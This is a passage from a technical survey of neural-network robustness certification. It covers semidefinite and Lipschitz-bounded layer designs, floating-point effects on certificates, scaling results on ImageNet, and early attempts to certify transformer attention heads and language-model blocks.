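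*Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan et al.) also gives direct evidence that a poor result can be due to the particular relaxation used. It added inequalities obtained by multiplying pairs of known linear ones, a selective version of the step towards the doubly non-negative program. This raised the share of certified cases from 35% to 70% on MNIST networks with about 1,000 nodes, and from 0% to 82% on those with about 10,000. The networks themselves did not change, so the earlier 0% was due entirely to loose bounds.

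Despite that result, the gap may not stay manageable as networks grow further. In experiments by Dathathri and colleagues, it widened with size for networks trained without regard to certification. Worst-case theory neither predicts that trend nor rules it out, so researchers have to measure the gap in larger networks.

The best reply to the worst-case results is that a developer can choose which network to certify. Many networks can compute the same function, and some are much easier to bound than others. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) showed that even a function as simple as the maximum of two numbers has no ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. But Mao and colleagues proved that with the tightest layer-wise relaxation, every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces has at least one network that can be bounded exactly.

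Their proof works by computing the true minimum and maximum of the network's output and appending a few neurons that clip the output to that range. The clipping does not change the output for real inputs, but it keeps the relaxed bound within that range. This is not a practical recipe, because the developer must already know the true minimum and maximum, which verification was supposed to find.

Training is a more practical approach because it can favour weights that give tight bounds, as it did for the networks in the SDP-CROWN tests. Certification by design goes further by avoiding the hard problem of analysing an arbitrary network.

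## Can a network be built so that the certificate always holds?

Certification by design builds the matrix inequality into each layer's structure, so no solver has to search for multipliers. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* that several such layers, derived in different ways by different groups, all satisfy the same small inequality.

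Let $W$ be any weight matrix, and let $T$ be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that

$$W^\top W \preceq T,$$

which means that $T - W^\top W$ is positive semidefinite. The theorem of Araujo and colleagues states that two kinds of layer built from $W$ and $T$ are 1-Lipschitz, so they never magnify a change in their input:

$$g(x) = W T^{-1/2} x + b, \qquad h(x) = x - 2\,W T^{-1} \varphi(W^\top x + b).$$

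The linear layer $g$ can feed into any activation function that never magnifies a change. The layer $h$ is residual, meaning it adds a correction to its input, as layers in many deep networks do. Its activation function $\varphi$ must have slopes between 0 and 1.

Both proofs are short. If two inputs to $g$ differ by $d$, the squared length of the output difference is $d^\top T^{-1/2} W^\top W T^{-1/2} d$, which is at most $\|d\|^2$ because $W^\top W \preceq T$. For $h$, let $q$ be the difference between the outputs of $\varphi$. Weighting each neuron's quadratic constraint by $1/T_{ii}$ and adding them up gives $q^\top T^{-1}(W^\top d - q) \ge 0$. Therefore

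$$\|d - 2WT^{-1}q\|^2 = \|d\|^2 - 4q^\top T^{-1}W^\top d + 4q^\top T^{-1}W^\top W T^{-1}q \;\le\; \|d\|^2 - 4q^\top T^{-1}(W^\top d - q) \;\le\; \|d\|^2.$$

The numbers $1/T_{ii}$ act as the multipliers. A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius of an image is its margin divided by $\sqrt2$, which takes one pass through the network to compute.

### Known layers as choices of $T$

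Each of the following layers uses a formula for $T$ that satisfies the inequality.

| Layer | Choice of $T$ | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | $\lVert W\rVert^2 I$ | linear |
| Orthogonal weights | $I$, with $W^\top W = I$ | linear |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | row sums of the absolute values in $W^\top W$ | linear |
| Convex potential layer (CPL) | $\lVert W\rVert^2 I$ | residual |
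| SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) | weighted row sums | residual |

The row sums work because a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least as large as the absolute values of the other entries in its row added together. Araujo and colleagues introduced the SLL, which gives each neuron a positive number $q_i$ and sets

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j \big|(W^\top W)_{ij}\big|\, \frac{q_j}{q_i}.$$

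Training adjusts the $q_i$ along with the weights.

A small example shows what these choices do. Take

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The row sums are 2 and 3, so $T = \mathrm{diag}(2,3)$, and

$$T - W^\top W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 0 and 2. The condition holds.

The original $W$ can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.618. The linear layer $WT^{-1/2}$ has singular values 1 and 0.408, so it stretches no vector and shrinks one direction to 41% of its length. Spectral normalisation divides all of $W$ by 1.618 and shrinks one direction to 38%. Such losses accumulate over many layers. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length, so designers prefer weights close to orthogonal. Araujo and colleagues proved that, among all choices of $T$ that pass the row-sum test, the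 AOL formula brings the scaled weights closest to orthogonal.

When both neurons of the residual layer are switched on, it multiplies its input by

$$I - 2WT^{-1}W^\top = \begin{bmatrix} -2/3 & -2/3 \\ -2/3 & 1/3 \end{bmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $-1$ and $2/3$. Without the scaling by $T$, the corresponding matrix would have an eigenvalue of $-4.24$, and the layer could magnify a change more than fourfold. With the SLL formula and $r = q_2/q_1$, $T$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1+r,\, 2+1/r)$. Setting $r=1$ gives the AOL choice, and setting $r = 1.618$ gives the choice used in spectral normalisation and CPL.

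An ordinary training step destroys the orthogonality of a weight matrix $W$. One early remedy adds a penalty that pushes $W^\top W$ towards $I$, but this leaves the weights only nearly orthogonal. Most later methods compute $W$ from an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For example, the Cayley transform computes $W = (I+\tfrac12B)(I-\tfrac12B)^{-1}$ with $B = \theta - \theta^\top$. Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of $-1$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) says that a program must evaluate such formulas and differentiate through them for every layer throughout training.

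### A programming error and the first billion-parameter network

A guarantee by design also depends on the code. The original SLL program added $10^{-6}$ to $q_i$ in the formula for $T$ to avoid dividing by zero. This made $T$ slightly too small, so the inequality could fail. If both values of $q_i$ in the example above were $10^{-6}$, $T$ would be half its proper size and the layer could magnify a change threefold.

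The team behind a later paper noticed the error, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For their largest CIFAR-10 network, with 236 million parameters, certified accuracy fell from 65.8% to 64.8% at radius 36/255 and from 27.3% to 20.6% at radius 1. The corrected figures come from a version that writes the $q_i$ as exponentials, which can never be zero. Araujo and colleagues had originally reported that SLL beat AOL at every radius on CIFAR-10, but after the correction SLL led only at 36/255.

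The largest SLL network had 1.1 billion parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it classified 32.1% of test images correctly and certified 23.2% at radius 36/255. The correction did not cover Tiny-ImageNet, so the 23.2% comes from the faulty program, and the true figure may be lower. Adding parameters helped less as the networks grew. The smallest version, with 167 million parameters, certified 19.5%, and the second largest already certified 23.0%.

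### An inequality that covers all the layers

Bounding each layer separately can make the bound for the whole network loose, because the next layer may shrink a change that the previous layer passed on at full strength. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) instead constructs the weights so that the full LipSDP inequality holds for the whole network.

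A network can be parameterized so that its LipSDP matrix equals $PP^\top$, which is always positive semidefinite. The matrix must also be block tridiagonal, and each of its diagonal blocks must be a diagonal matrix. It is block tridiagonal if $P$ has blocks only on its diagonal and just below it. To make the diagonal blocks diagonal, each layer needs two matrices $A$ and $B$ with $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$, which an extended Cayley transform computes from unrestricted parameters.

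The result is equivalent to a chain of "sandwich" layers,

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\varphi\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}} + b\big),$$

where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of positive trainable numbers. To see that this layer is 1-Lipschitz, let $d$ be the change in its input and $p$ the change in the neuron outputs multiplied by $\Psi$. Weighting the quadratic constraints by the entries of $\Psi^2$ gives $\|p\|^2 \le \sqrt2\,p^\top B d$. The squared change in the output is then

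$$2\|A^\top p\|^2 = 2\|p\|^2 - 2\|B^\top p\|^2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt2\,p^\top B d - 2\|B^\top p\|^2 \;\le\; \|d\|^2,$$

where the last step holds because $\|d - \sqrt2 B^\top p\|^2$ is never negative.

Wang and Manchester proved that this construction is complete: a network satisfies the LipSDP inequality for a given bound if and only if the construction can produce it. It therefore excludes no network that LipSDP could have certified at that bound. For example, it includes the two-neuron network for $|x|$ at a bound of 1. The layer uses $\Psi = I$,

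$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad A = \frac12\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the output layer adds the two results and divides by $\sqrt2$.

To measure the difference in tightness, they trained networks with a Lipschitz bound of 10 to imitate a square wave. The wave jumps between 0 and 1, so the best fit uses the steepest slope the bound allows. The steepest slope a search found was 94.0% of the bound for sandwich layers, 67.9% for SLL, 64.5% for orthogonal layers and 47.9% for AOL.

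On Tiny-ImageNet, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 33.4% accuracy and 24.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, beating the SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters on both measures. On CIFAR-100, however, the largest SLL network certified slightly more images than a sandwich network with about a ninth as many parameters.

Sandwich layers do not need a semidefinite solver, but their Cayley transform requires inverting a matrix. A convolutional layer needs a separate inversion for each spatial frequency, or 544 inversions for a 32-by-32 image. Doubling the image's height and width roughly quadruples this number.

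### How LipNeXt reached two billion parameters

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided both the inversions and the convolutions. Their network handles an image as a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. Its standard version has 32 blocks, and each block computes

$$Z = \varphi\big(M R^\top S(R(X + p)) + b\big).$$

Here $X$ is the input grid, $p$ is a trainable number that marks each position, and $R$ and $M$ are square orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. The network's width is its number of channels. With 5,792 channels and 32 blocks of two matrices each, the network has about 2.1 billion parameters.

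The spatial shift $S$ lets neighbouring positions exchange information. It moves one sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and values that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. Since this only rearranges numbers, it preserves lengths exactly. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution of one channel with this wrap-around rule preserves all lengths only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$, so any such convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shift, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

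The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. All its slopes are 1 or $-1$, whereas ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, so small changes to those inputs don't affect its output. The network has no attention layers, whose Lipschitz constants are hard to control.

During training, the program updates the orthogonal matrices directly. The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves that surface. Hu and colleagues remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface and turn the remainder into a small matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$. They then multiply the current weights by

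$$\exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac12A^2 + \tfrac16A^3 + \dots$$

This matrix is orthogonal, so the new weights are too. The network can then use its stored weights directly, without computing a Cayley transform or a similar formula in every pass.

Computing the exact exponential at each step would take too long, so the program usually cuts the series short. It stops at $A^2$ for the smallest updates, at $A^3$ or $A^4$ for larger ones, and computes the exact exponential only for the largest. Each update adds at most five matrix multiplications.

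### What truncation and rounding do to the guarantee

A truncated exponential is not exactly orthogonal. For a rotation of the plane by a small angle $t$, stopping the series at $A^2$ gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + t^4/4}$. At the largest angle for which the program would stop there, about 0.035 radians, the stretch is about 2 parts in 10 million. This error always lengthens vectors, so it can accumulate. Ten thousand such steps would stretch vectors by up to 0.2%, and the stretch factors of the matrices in all 32 blocks multiply.

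Hu and colleagues remove the accumulated error at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) by using a singular value decomposition to replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. A network saved right after this step is orthogonal except for rounding.

Rounding is harder to dismiss because Hu and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a number format with only 8 significant binary digits. Storing a number this way can change it by up to 0.4%. For an orthogonal matrix with 5,792 rows, a simple worst-case calculation shows only that the rounded version has a norm of at most 1.30. The real norm is probably much closer to 1 because the errors partly cancel, but a proof needs a guaranteed bound on the norm of every matrix, and *LipNeXt* does not give one. Brau and colleagues comment that whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

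A user could fix this part by computing a guaranteed upper bound on the norm of every stored matrix and dividing the certified radius by the product of these bounds. The calculation must never underestimate a norm. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that returned a Lipschitz bound of 0 for a network with two tiny weights, which would make every certified radius infinite.

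Rounding also affects the network while it runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network running in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He tested a certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own on three small image classifiers. For each classifier, he found images whose answer was certified not to change within some radius, but the running network gave a different answer inside that radius.

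With 32-bit numbers, these radii were at most about $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. With float16, a 16-bit format, they ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009. The rounding error in bfloat16 is eight times as large as in float16. If the radii grew in proportion, the largest would be about 0.07, half the radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) that Hu and colleagues used. LipNeXt is a very different network, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that LipNeXt's rounding error should be analysed properly.

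At the usual radii, Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images on normally trained classifiers. He then changed the MNIST classifier by adding a million to every output of the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The accuracy barely changed, and the certified Lipschitz bound stayed the same because it ignores biases. But the large numbers amplified the rounding errors, and at least 24 of the 9,549 test images certified at radius 0.3 then had false certificates. Someone who controls the weights can therefore cause certificates to fail that would hold in exact arithmetic.

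Murray bounds the rounding error separately and requires the margin to exceed that bound as well. On his networks the check took milliseconds per image, and only the CIFAR-10 classifier lost much certified accuracy. The method covers fully connected networks and would have to be extended to cover LipNeXt.

### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is a much harder test than CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii 36/255 and 1. The table compares them with LiResNet and BRONet, two earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly, followed by certified accuracy.

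| Network | Parameters | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%; 35.0% | 18.8%; 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%; 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3%; 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%; 40.3% | 40.2%; 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%; 41.2% | 41.0%; 22.4% |

The improvement is large at radius 1, but at 36/255 the two-billion-parameter network certified only half a percentage point more than BRONet, which had less than a twentieth of the parameters but trained on extra images from a generative model. LipNeXt did not use such images on ImageNet, so it might gain from them too.

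These radii are small. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, an attacker who spreads a change of 36/255 evenly over all colour values alters each by less than a tenth of one brightness step. At radius 1, the attacker alters each by about two thirds of a step.

Hu and colleagues used 400 of the ImageNet classes to study the effect of size at radius 1. Their results with 32 blocks were as follows.

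| Width | Parameters, approx. | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Most of the gain came from classifying more images correctly, since the share of correct answers that had a proof stayed between 56% and 58%.

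Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 blocks gave only 26.8%, slightly less than 64 blocks did. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how many images can be certified when network designs differ. On Tiny-ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0% of images at radius 36/255, while an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2%.

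### What the restriction costs in accuracy

Unrestricted classifiers passed 75% accuracy on ImageNet in the mid-2010s, and the best now reach roughly 90%. The best LipNeXt result is more than 30 points below the best of these, even when no proof is required. The comparison is not entirely fair, because many of the best classifiers were also trained on far more images, but the gap is still too large for most practical uses.

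The 1-Lipschitz condition alone does not explain this loss. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest. If an unrestricted classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, dividing its scores by 1,000 gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions with margins 1,000 times smaller. A particular architecture may be unable to represent that function, but Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Whether the same is true for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes, is an open question.

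Much of the loss in accuracy comes from requiring large margins. A two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network trained for radius 1 was 16 points less accurate on clean images than one with the same architecture trained for radius 36/255. In Wang and Manchester's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all the restricted networks except AOL were more accurate on clean images than an ordinary convolutional network when the bound was suitably loose, but they lost accuracy when it was too tight. These tests used modest networks, so they don't show that restricted networks can match the best unrestricted ones.

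The loss shrinks slowly as networks grow. In the tests on 400 classes, each doubling of the parameters added 2.3 to 3.2 points of clean accuracy. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added only about one point at either radius. With only that one comparison, it is unclear whether progress is slowing.

More data also helps, and larger networks may need it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt further without extra data improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy. With generated images added, a network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its certified accuracy fell from 81.7% at 36/255 to 55.8% at 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, but they doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

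### Does a formula count as a semidefinite certificate?

The largest LipNeXt has roughly 800 times as many parameters as ConvLarge, the largest network in the SDP-CROWN tests. The relevance of this comparison to semidefinite certificates depends on whether a formula can replace a solver.

The case for counting this construction as a semidefinite certificate is that the proof does not depend on how someone found the numbers in it. Anyone can check the proof for an SLL layer by computing the smallest eigenvalue of $T - W^\top W$ from the layer's matrices $W$ and $T$. Araujo and colleagues describe their layers as analytical solutions of a semidefinite program. The case is even stronger for Sandwich layers because they cover exactly the networks that satisfy the LipSDP inequality.

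The objection is that these methods avoid the difficult part of semidefinite certification, which is finding multipliers for a network that already exists. Their success therefore doesn't show whether a solver could handle a network of the same size with ordinary weights. LipNeXt also uses very little of the semidefinite method. Its activation, the absolute value, satisfies only $p^2 - q^2 \ge 0$, where $p$ and $q$ are the changes in a neuron's input and output, which is weaker than the usual quadratic constraint.

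For a network with one hidden layer and orthogonal matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, setting $\rho$ and all multipliers to 1 turns the certificate's expression into

$$\|d\|^2 - \|W_2q\|^2 - \big(\|W_1d\|^2 - \|q\|^2\big) = 0.$$

The certificate's matrix is all zeros, whatever the weights are. This is a valid semidefinite certificate, but it only proves a bound of 1, which the product of the layer norms already gives.

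SLL and sandwich layers do use the slopes of their activation functions, and their multipliers depend on the weights. If only certificates like these count as truly semidefinite, the largest network among these designs is the SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters. Its published certified accuracy still comes from the faulty program.

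## Can transformers and language models be certified this way?

LipNeXt has no attention layers, but nearly all large language models are transformers, which depend on attention. The semidefinite certificates published for language models appear to cover only single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Researchers have trained a whole transformer with a small Lipschitz bound, but it lost almost half its accuracy.

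A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, which gives a score $s_j$ for each token $j$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

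$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and an ordinary feed-forward network.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. A small case shows the effect. Let each token be a single number, set all three weight matrices to 1, and give the head the tokens $x$, $R$ and $-R$. The output for the token $x$ is

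$$y(x) = \frac{x e^{x^2} + R e^{Rx} - R e^{-Rx}}{e^{x^2} + e^{Rx} + e^{-Rx}},$$

and its slope at $x = 0$ is $(1 + 2R^2)/3$. The slope is 1 for $R = 1$, 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. With $R = 10$, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to about 0.67. The slope grows with the square of $R$ because the scores change $R$ times as fast as $x$, and they shift weight between two values that lie $2R$ apart. No finite number bounds the slope for every $R$, so this kind of attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

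The argument behind LipSDP uses only the differences between two inputs, so it also fails for the product. When a query and a key both change, the change in their product depends on their original sizes as well as on the differences.

The softmax itself adds little difficulty to certification. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 in every $p$-norm, while many earlier papers had assumed 1.

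### Long texts and layer normalisation

Attention becomes Lipschitz if the designer replaces the dot product. One option is to score two tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, but Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, a transformer design from 2023, divides queries and keys by their lengths before multiplying them. Nair improves the known bound for this version, but the bound's largest term still grows with the square of the number of tokens, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies that term by 10,000. This is an upper bound, so the true Lipschitz constant may grow more slowly.

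Growth with length also depends on how one measures a change. If one measures it by the token that changes most, then for fixed weights, a weighted average of the values cannot change by more than the largest change in any value, however many tokens there are. The scores still need a separate bound, which requires a limit on the size of the tokens.

Layer normalisation provides such a limit. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the vectors that enter attention cannot be arbitrarily large. But the division can magnify changes in the input. A token with entries $s$ and $-s$ becomes $1$ and $-1$ for any positive $s$. If $s = 0.001$, swapping the two entries changes the output 1,000 times as much as the input, and this ratio grows without limit as $s$ shrinks.

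Most programs add a small number to the variance before taking the square root. If that number is $10^{-5}$, a common choice, the factor is at most about 316. A transformer with 12 blocks and two normalisations per block would still have a worst-case product of about $10^{60}$ from the normalisations alone.

### A transformer trained with a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalisation and instead capped the norm of every weight matrix at a chosen maximum $\sigma_{\max}$ after each training step. The norm is the spectral norm, rescaled to account for the matrix's shape.

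They compared several ways of doing this. Spectral normalisation also shrinks directions that were already small enough. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, applies two polynomials in turn to every singular value $\sigma$:

$$p_1(\sigma) = \sigma - \alpha\sigma^3, \qquad p_2(\sigma) = \sigma + \alpha\sigma^3.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 falls by only 0.0003%. Replacing $W$ by $W - \alpha WW^\top W$ applies $p_1$ to the singular values, so the program does not have to compute them. The method relies on Muon, a training algorithm whose updates have a known maximum norm. Newhouse and colleagues proved that there is always an $\alpha$ that cancels the growth one update can cause.

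The architecture needed changes too. An ordinary residual connection can double a change in its input even if the layer is 1-Lipschitz, so they used one that outputs $\frac{N-1}{N}$ of the input plus $\frac1N$ of the layer's result, where $N$ is the number of layers. They also divided the attention scores by the vector dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$, which gives attention a Lipschitz bound that does not depend on the length of the text, provided that its inputs have norm at most 1. They replaced the activation function because the original squared its output and so had no maximum slope.

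The largest networks had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. The baseline was a highly tuned version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

| Model | Largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Tokens predicted correctly | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no limit | none | 39.4% | 3.28 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 |
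| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.28 |

The model with the bound of 10 had a much higher loss than the baseline. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27. The model that matched the baseline also trained on four times as much text.

Small models did much better. A three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published baseline, although that baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

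### What bounds of 10 and $10^{264}$ would certify

Newhouse and colleagues measure a token's vector by its root mean square (RMS), and a whole text by the largest RMS of any token. A bound of 10 means that if every embedding changes by at most $r$, the model's next-token scores change by at most $10r$, with both changes measured in RMS.

That is an average over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a proof has to allow for the whole change falling on the two leading tokens. The gap between their logits could then shrink by about $3{,}160\,r$. If the leading token is 20 times as likely as the runner-up, the gap is about 3, and the prediction is safe for $r$ below about 0.001. Embeddings in this model have an RMS of at most 1, so the certificate covers changes of roughly 0.1% of an embedding's size. Using the output layer's actual weights could give a larger radius.

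The bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to certify anything useful. It can guarantee an output change of less than 1 only for input changes smaller than $10^{-264}$. Standard 64-bit numbers near 1 are about $10^{-16}$ apart, so any change to an ordinary stored embedding would be far larger than that limit.

The number is so large because the bounds for successive layers multiply. With a maximum norm of 16, the two weight matrices of a feed-forward layer can together magnify a change by a factor of about 227. Larger activations also raise the bound for the next attention layer, as larger values of $R$ did in the three-token example. The largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. They take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case, but observed activations do not give an upper bound on the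 true Lipschitz constant.

They suggest tightening the bound in future work with methods like LipSDP. Someone would first have to extend LipSDP to attention, and even then a global bound might be far too large. On random networks, certificates that cover only a small set of inputs, such as those of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, have improved on the norm product far more than LipSDP has.

### A semidefinite relaxation of one attention head

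*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) takes this local approach. Each token's vector may move within a ball around its actual value, and the program bounds how far the head's output can move in a chosen direction. That direction could represent the head's direct effect on the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens.

As in the 2018 relaxation of ReLU networks, a positive semidefinite matrix represents pairwise products of variables. Here the variables are the token perturbations $u_j$ and the attention weights $a_j$. The scores contain products of two perturbations, and the output contains the products $a_j u_j$. The scores and output are both linear in the matrix entries, so the program can relate each token's weight to the value it contributes.

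The softmax needs one more step, which relates each weight $a_j$ to its logarithm $t_j$ by $a_j = e^{t_j}$. The region on or above the curve $a_j = e^{t_j}$ is convex, and solvers can represent it exactly with an exponential cone constraint. The region below the curve is not convex, so the program bounds $a_j$ from above by the straight line that joins the ends of the curve over the possible range of $t_j$. If that range has width $w$ and the weight is at most $a$, the line lies at most $aw^2/8$ above the curve.

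Halving the radius of the balls roughly halves $w$ and so quarters this error. Ataei proves that the total error also shrinks with the square of the radius, while the range of the output shrinks only in proportion to the radius. The certificate therefore becomes almost exact for small enough balls.

Bounds that use only an interval for each score lack this property. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound of that type. Ataei shows that on some heads such a bound overestimates by a fixed share of the output's range, however small the radius. The bound may combine a token's best score with its best value even if no perturbation produces both.

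### Results on GPT-2

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. Each head had five tokens, all of which could change. The table shows the median overestimate as a percentage of the range over which the perturbation can move the output. The radius is a percentage of the size of each token's vector after layer normalisation. α-CROWN is the bound-propagation program that SDP-CROWN extends.

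| Radius | Conic program | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 52.7% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 172% |

The conic program gave the tighter bound in every case. Ataei had to measure the overestimate against the worst perturbation that a search found, but more thorough searches hardly changed it.

The advantage comes from treating the head as a whole. Bound propagation bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases, even when no single perturbation could cause them all. The variance in layer normalisation is an extreme example. GPT-2 small has 768 entries per token, and bounding each entry's square separately overestimates the variance's second-order term by a factor of 767. In Ataei's study of blocks that included feed-forward layers and normalisation, the median predicted overestimate of the second-order part was 140-fold. CROWN, the simpler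 version of α-CROWN, was looser still. A semidefinite method that covered whole blocks might avoid much of this overestimation, but Ataei leaves that to future work.

The bounds become loose at larger radii because GPT-2's attention is very sensitive. At a radius of 1%, the upper limit on a head's least certain attention weight was typically about 14 times its lower limit. Splitting the score ranges into cases, with 24 semidefinite programs per head, reduced the median overestimate on one prompt from 8.7% to 2.0%.

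Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens when both vary within boxes. Once the scores can move by a moderate amount, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error below 1/200 of the output's range on every head, unless P = NP. The proof does not cover tokens that vary within balls, and the complexity of that case with several tokens is unknown.

Computation is a more immediate obstacle. The matrix has 193 rows for each token, even after Ataei removes all directions that do not affect the head. The median solving time on four processor threads was 22 seconds for 5 tokens, 115 seconds for 9 and 382 seconds for 13, growing roughly with the cube of the number of tokens. At GPT-2's full length of 1,024 tokens, the matrix would take up about 312 gigabytes. If the cubic growth continued, solving for one head would take about six years.

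A less connected version of the program grows only linearly with the number of tokens and keeps the same theoretical guarantee, but Ataei did not measure its accuracy.

Solver error matters in these programs too. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, a permitted input reached a value above the solver's reported maximum. Ataei therefore recomputes a guaranteed bound from the multipliers.

### What BlockCert proves about TinyLlama

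A certificate for a whole model could combine certificates for its blocks. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves a theorem of this kind with Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Suppose that someone replaces each block of a model with a substitute. If the substitute for block $i$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon_i$, and block $j$ and its substitute have Lipschitz constants of at most $L_j$, the final outputs differ by at most

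$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

The theorem is proven, but its conditions have not been proven to hold for any real language model. Andric applied it to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ are the largest that occurred on ten test prompts with 251 tokens in total, so they are not guaranteed bounds for other texts. The substitute blocks were copies with the same weights, run by a different program, so it is unsurprising that the rebuilt model had almost exactly the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error, as the original.

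Only the Lipschitz bounds for the feed-forward layers of five TinyLlama blocks have a formal guarantee. For inputs in a ball of radius 1, Andric certified constants between about 1,100 and 1,900, using bound propagation rather than a semidefinite program. The bounds have to be local because these layers, like attention, multiply two quantities that depend on the input.

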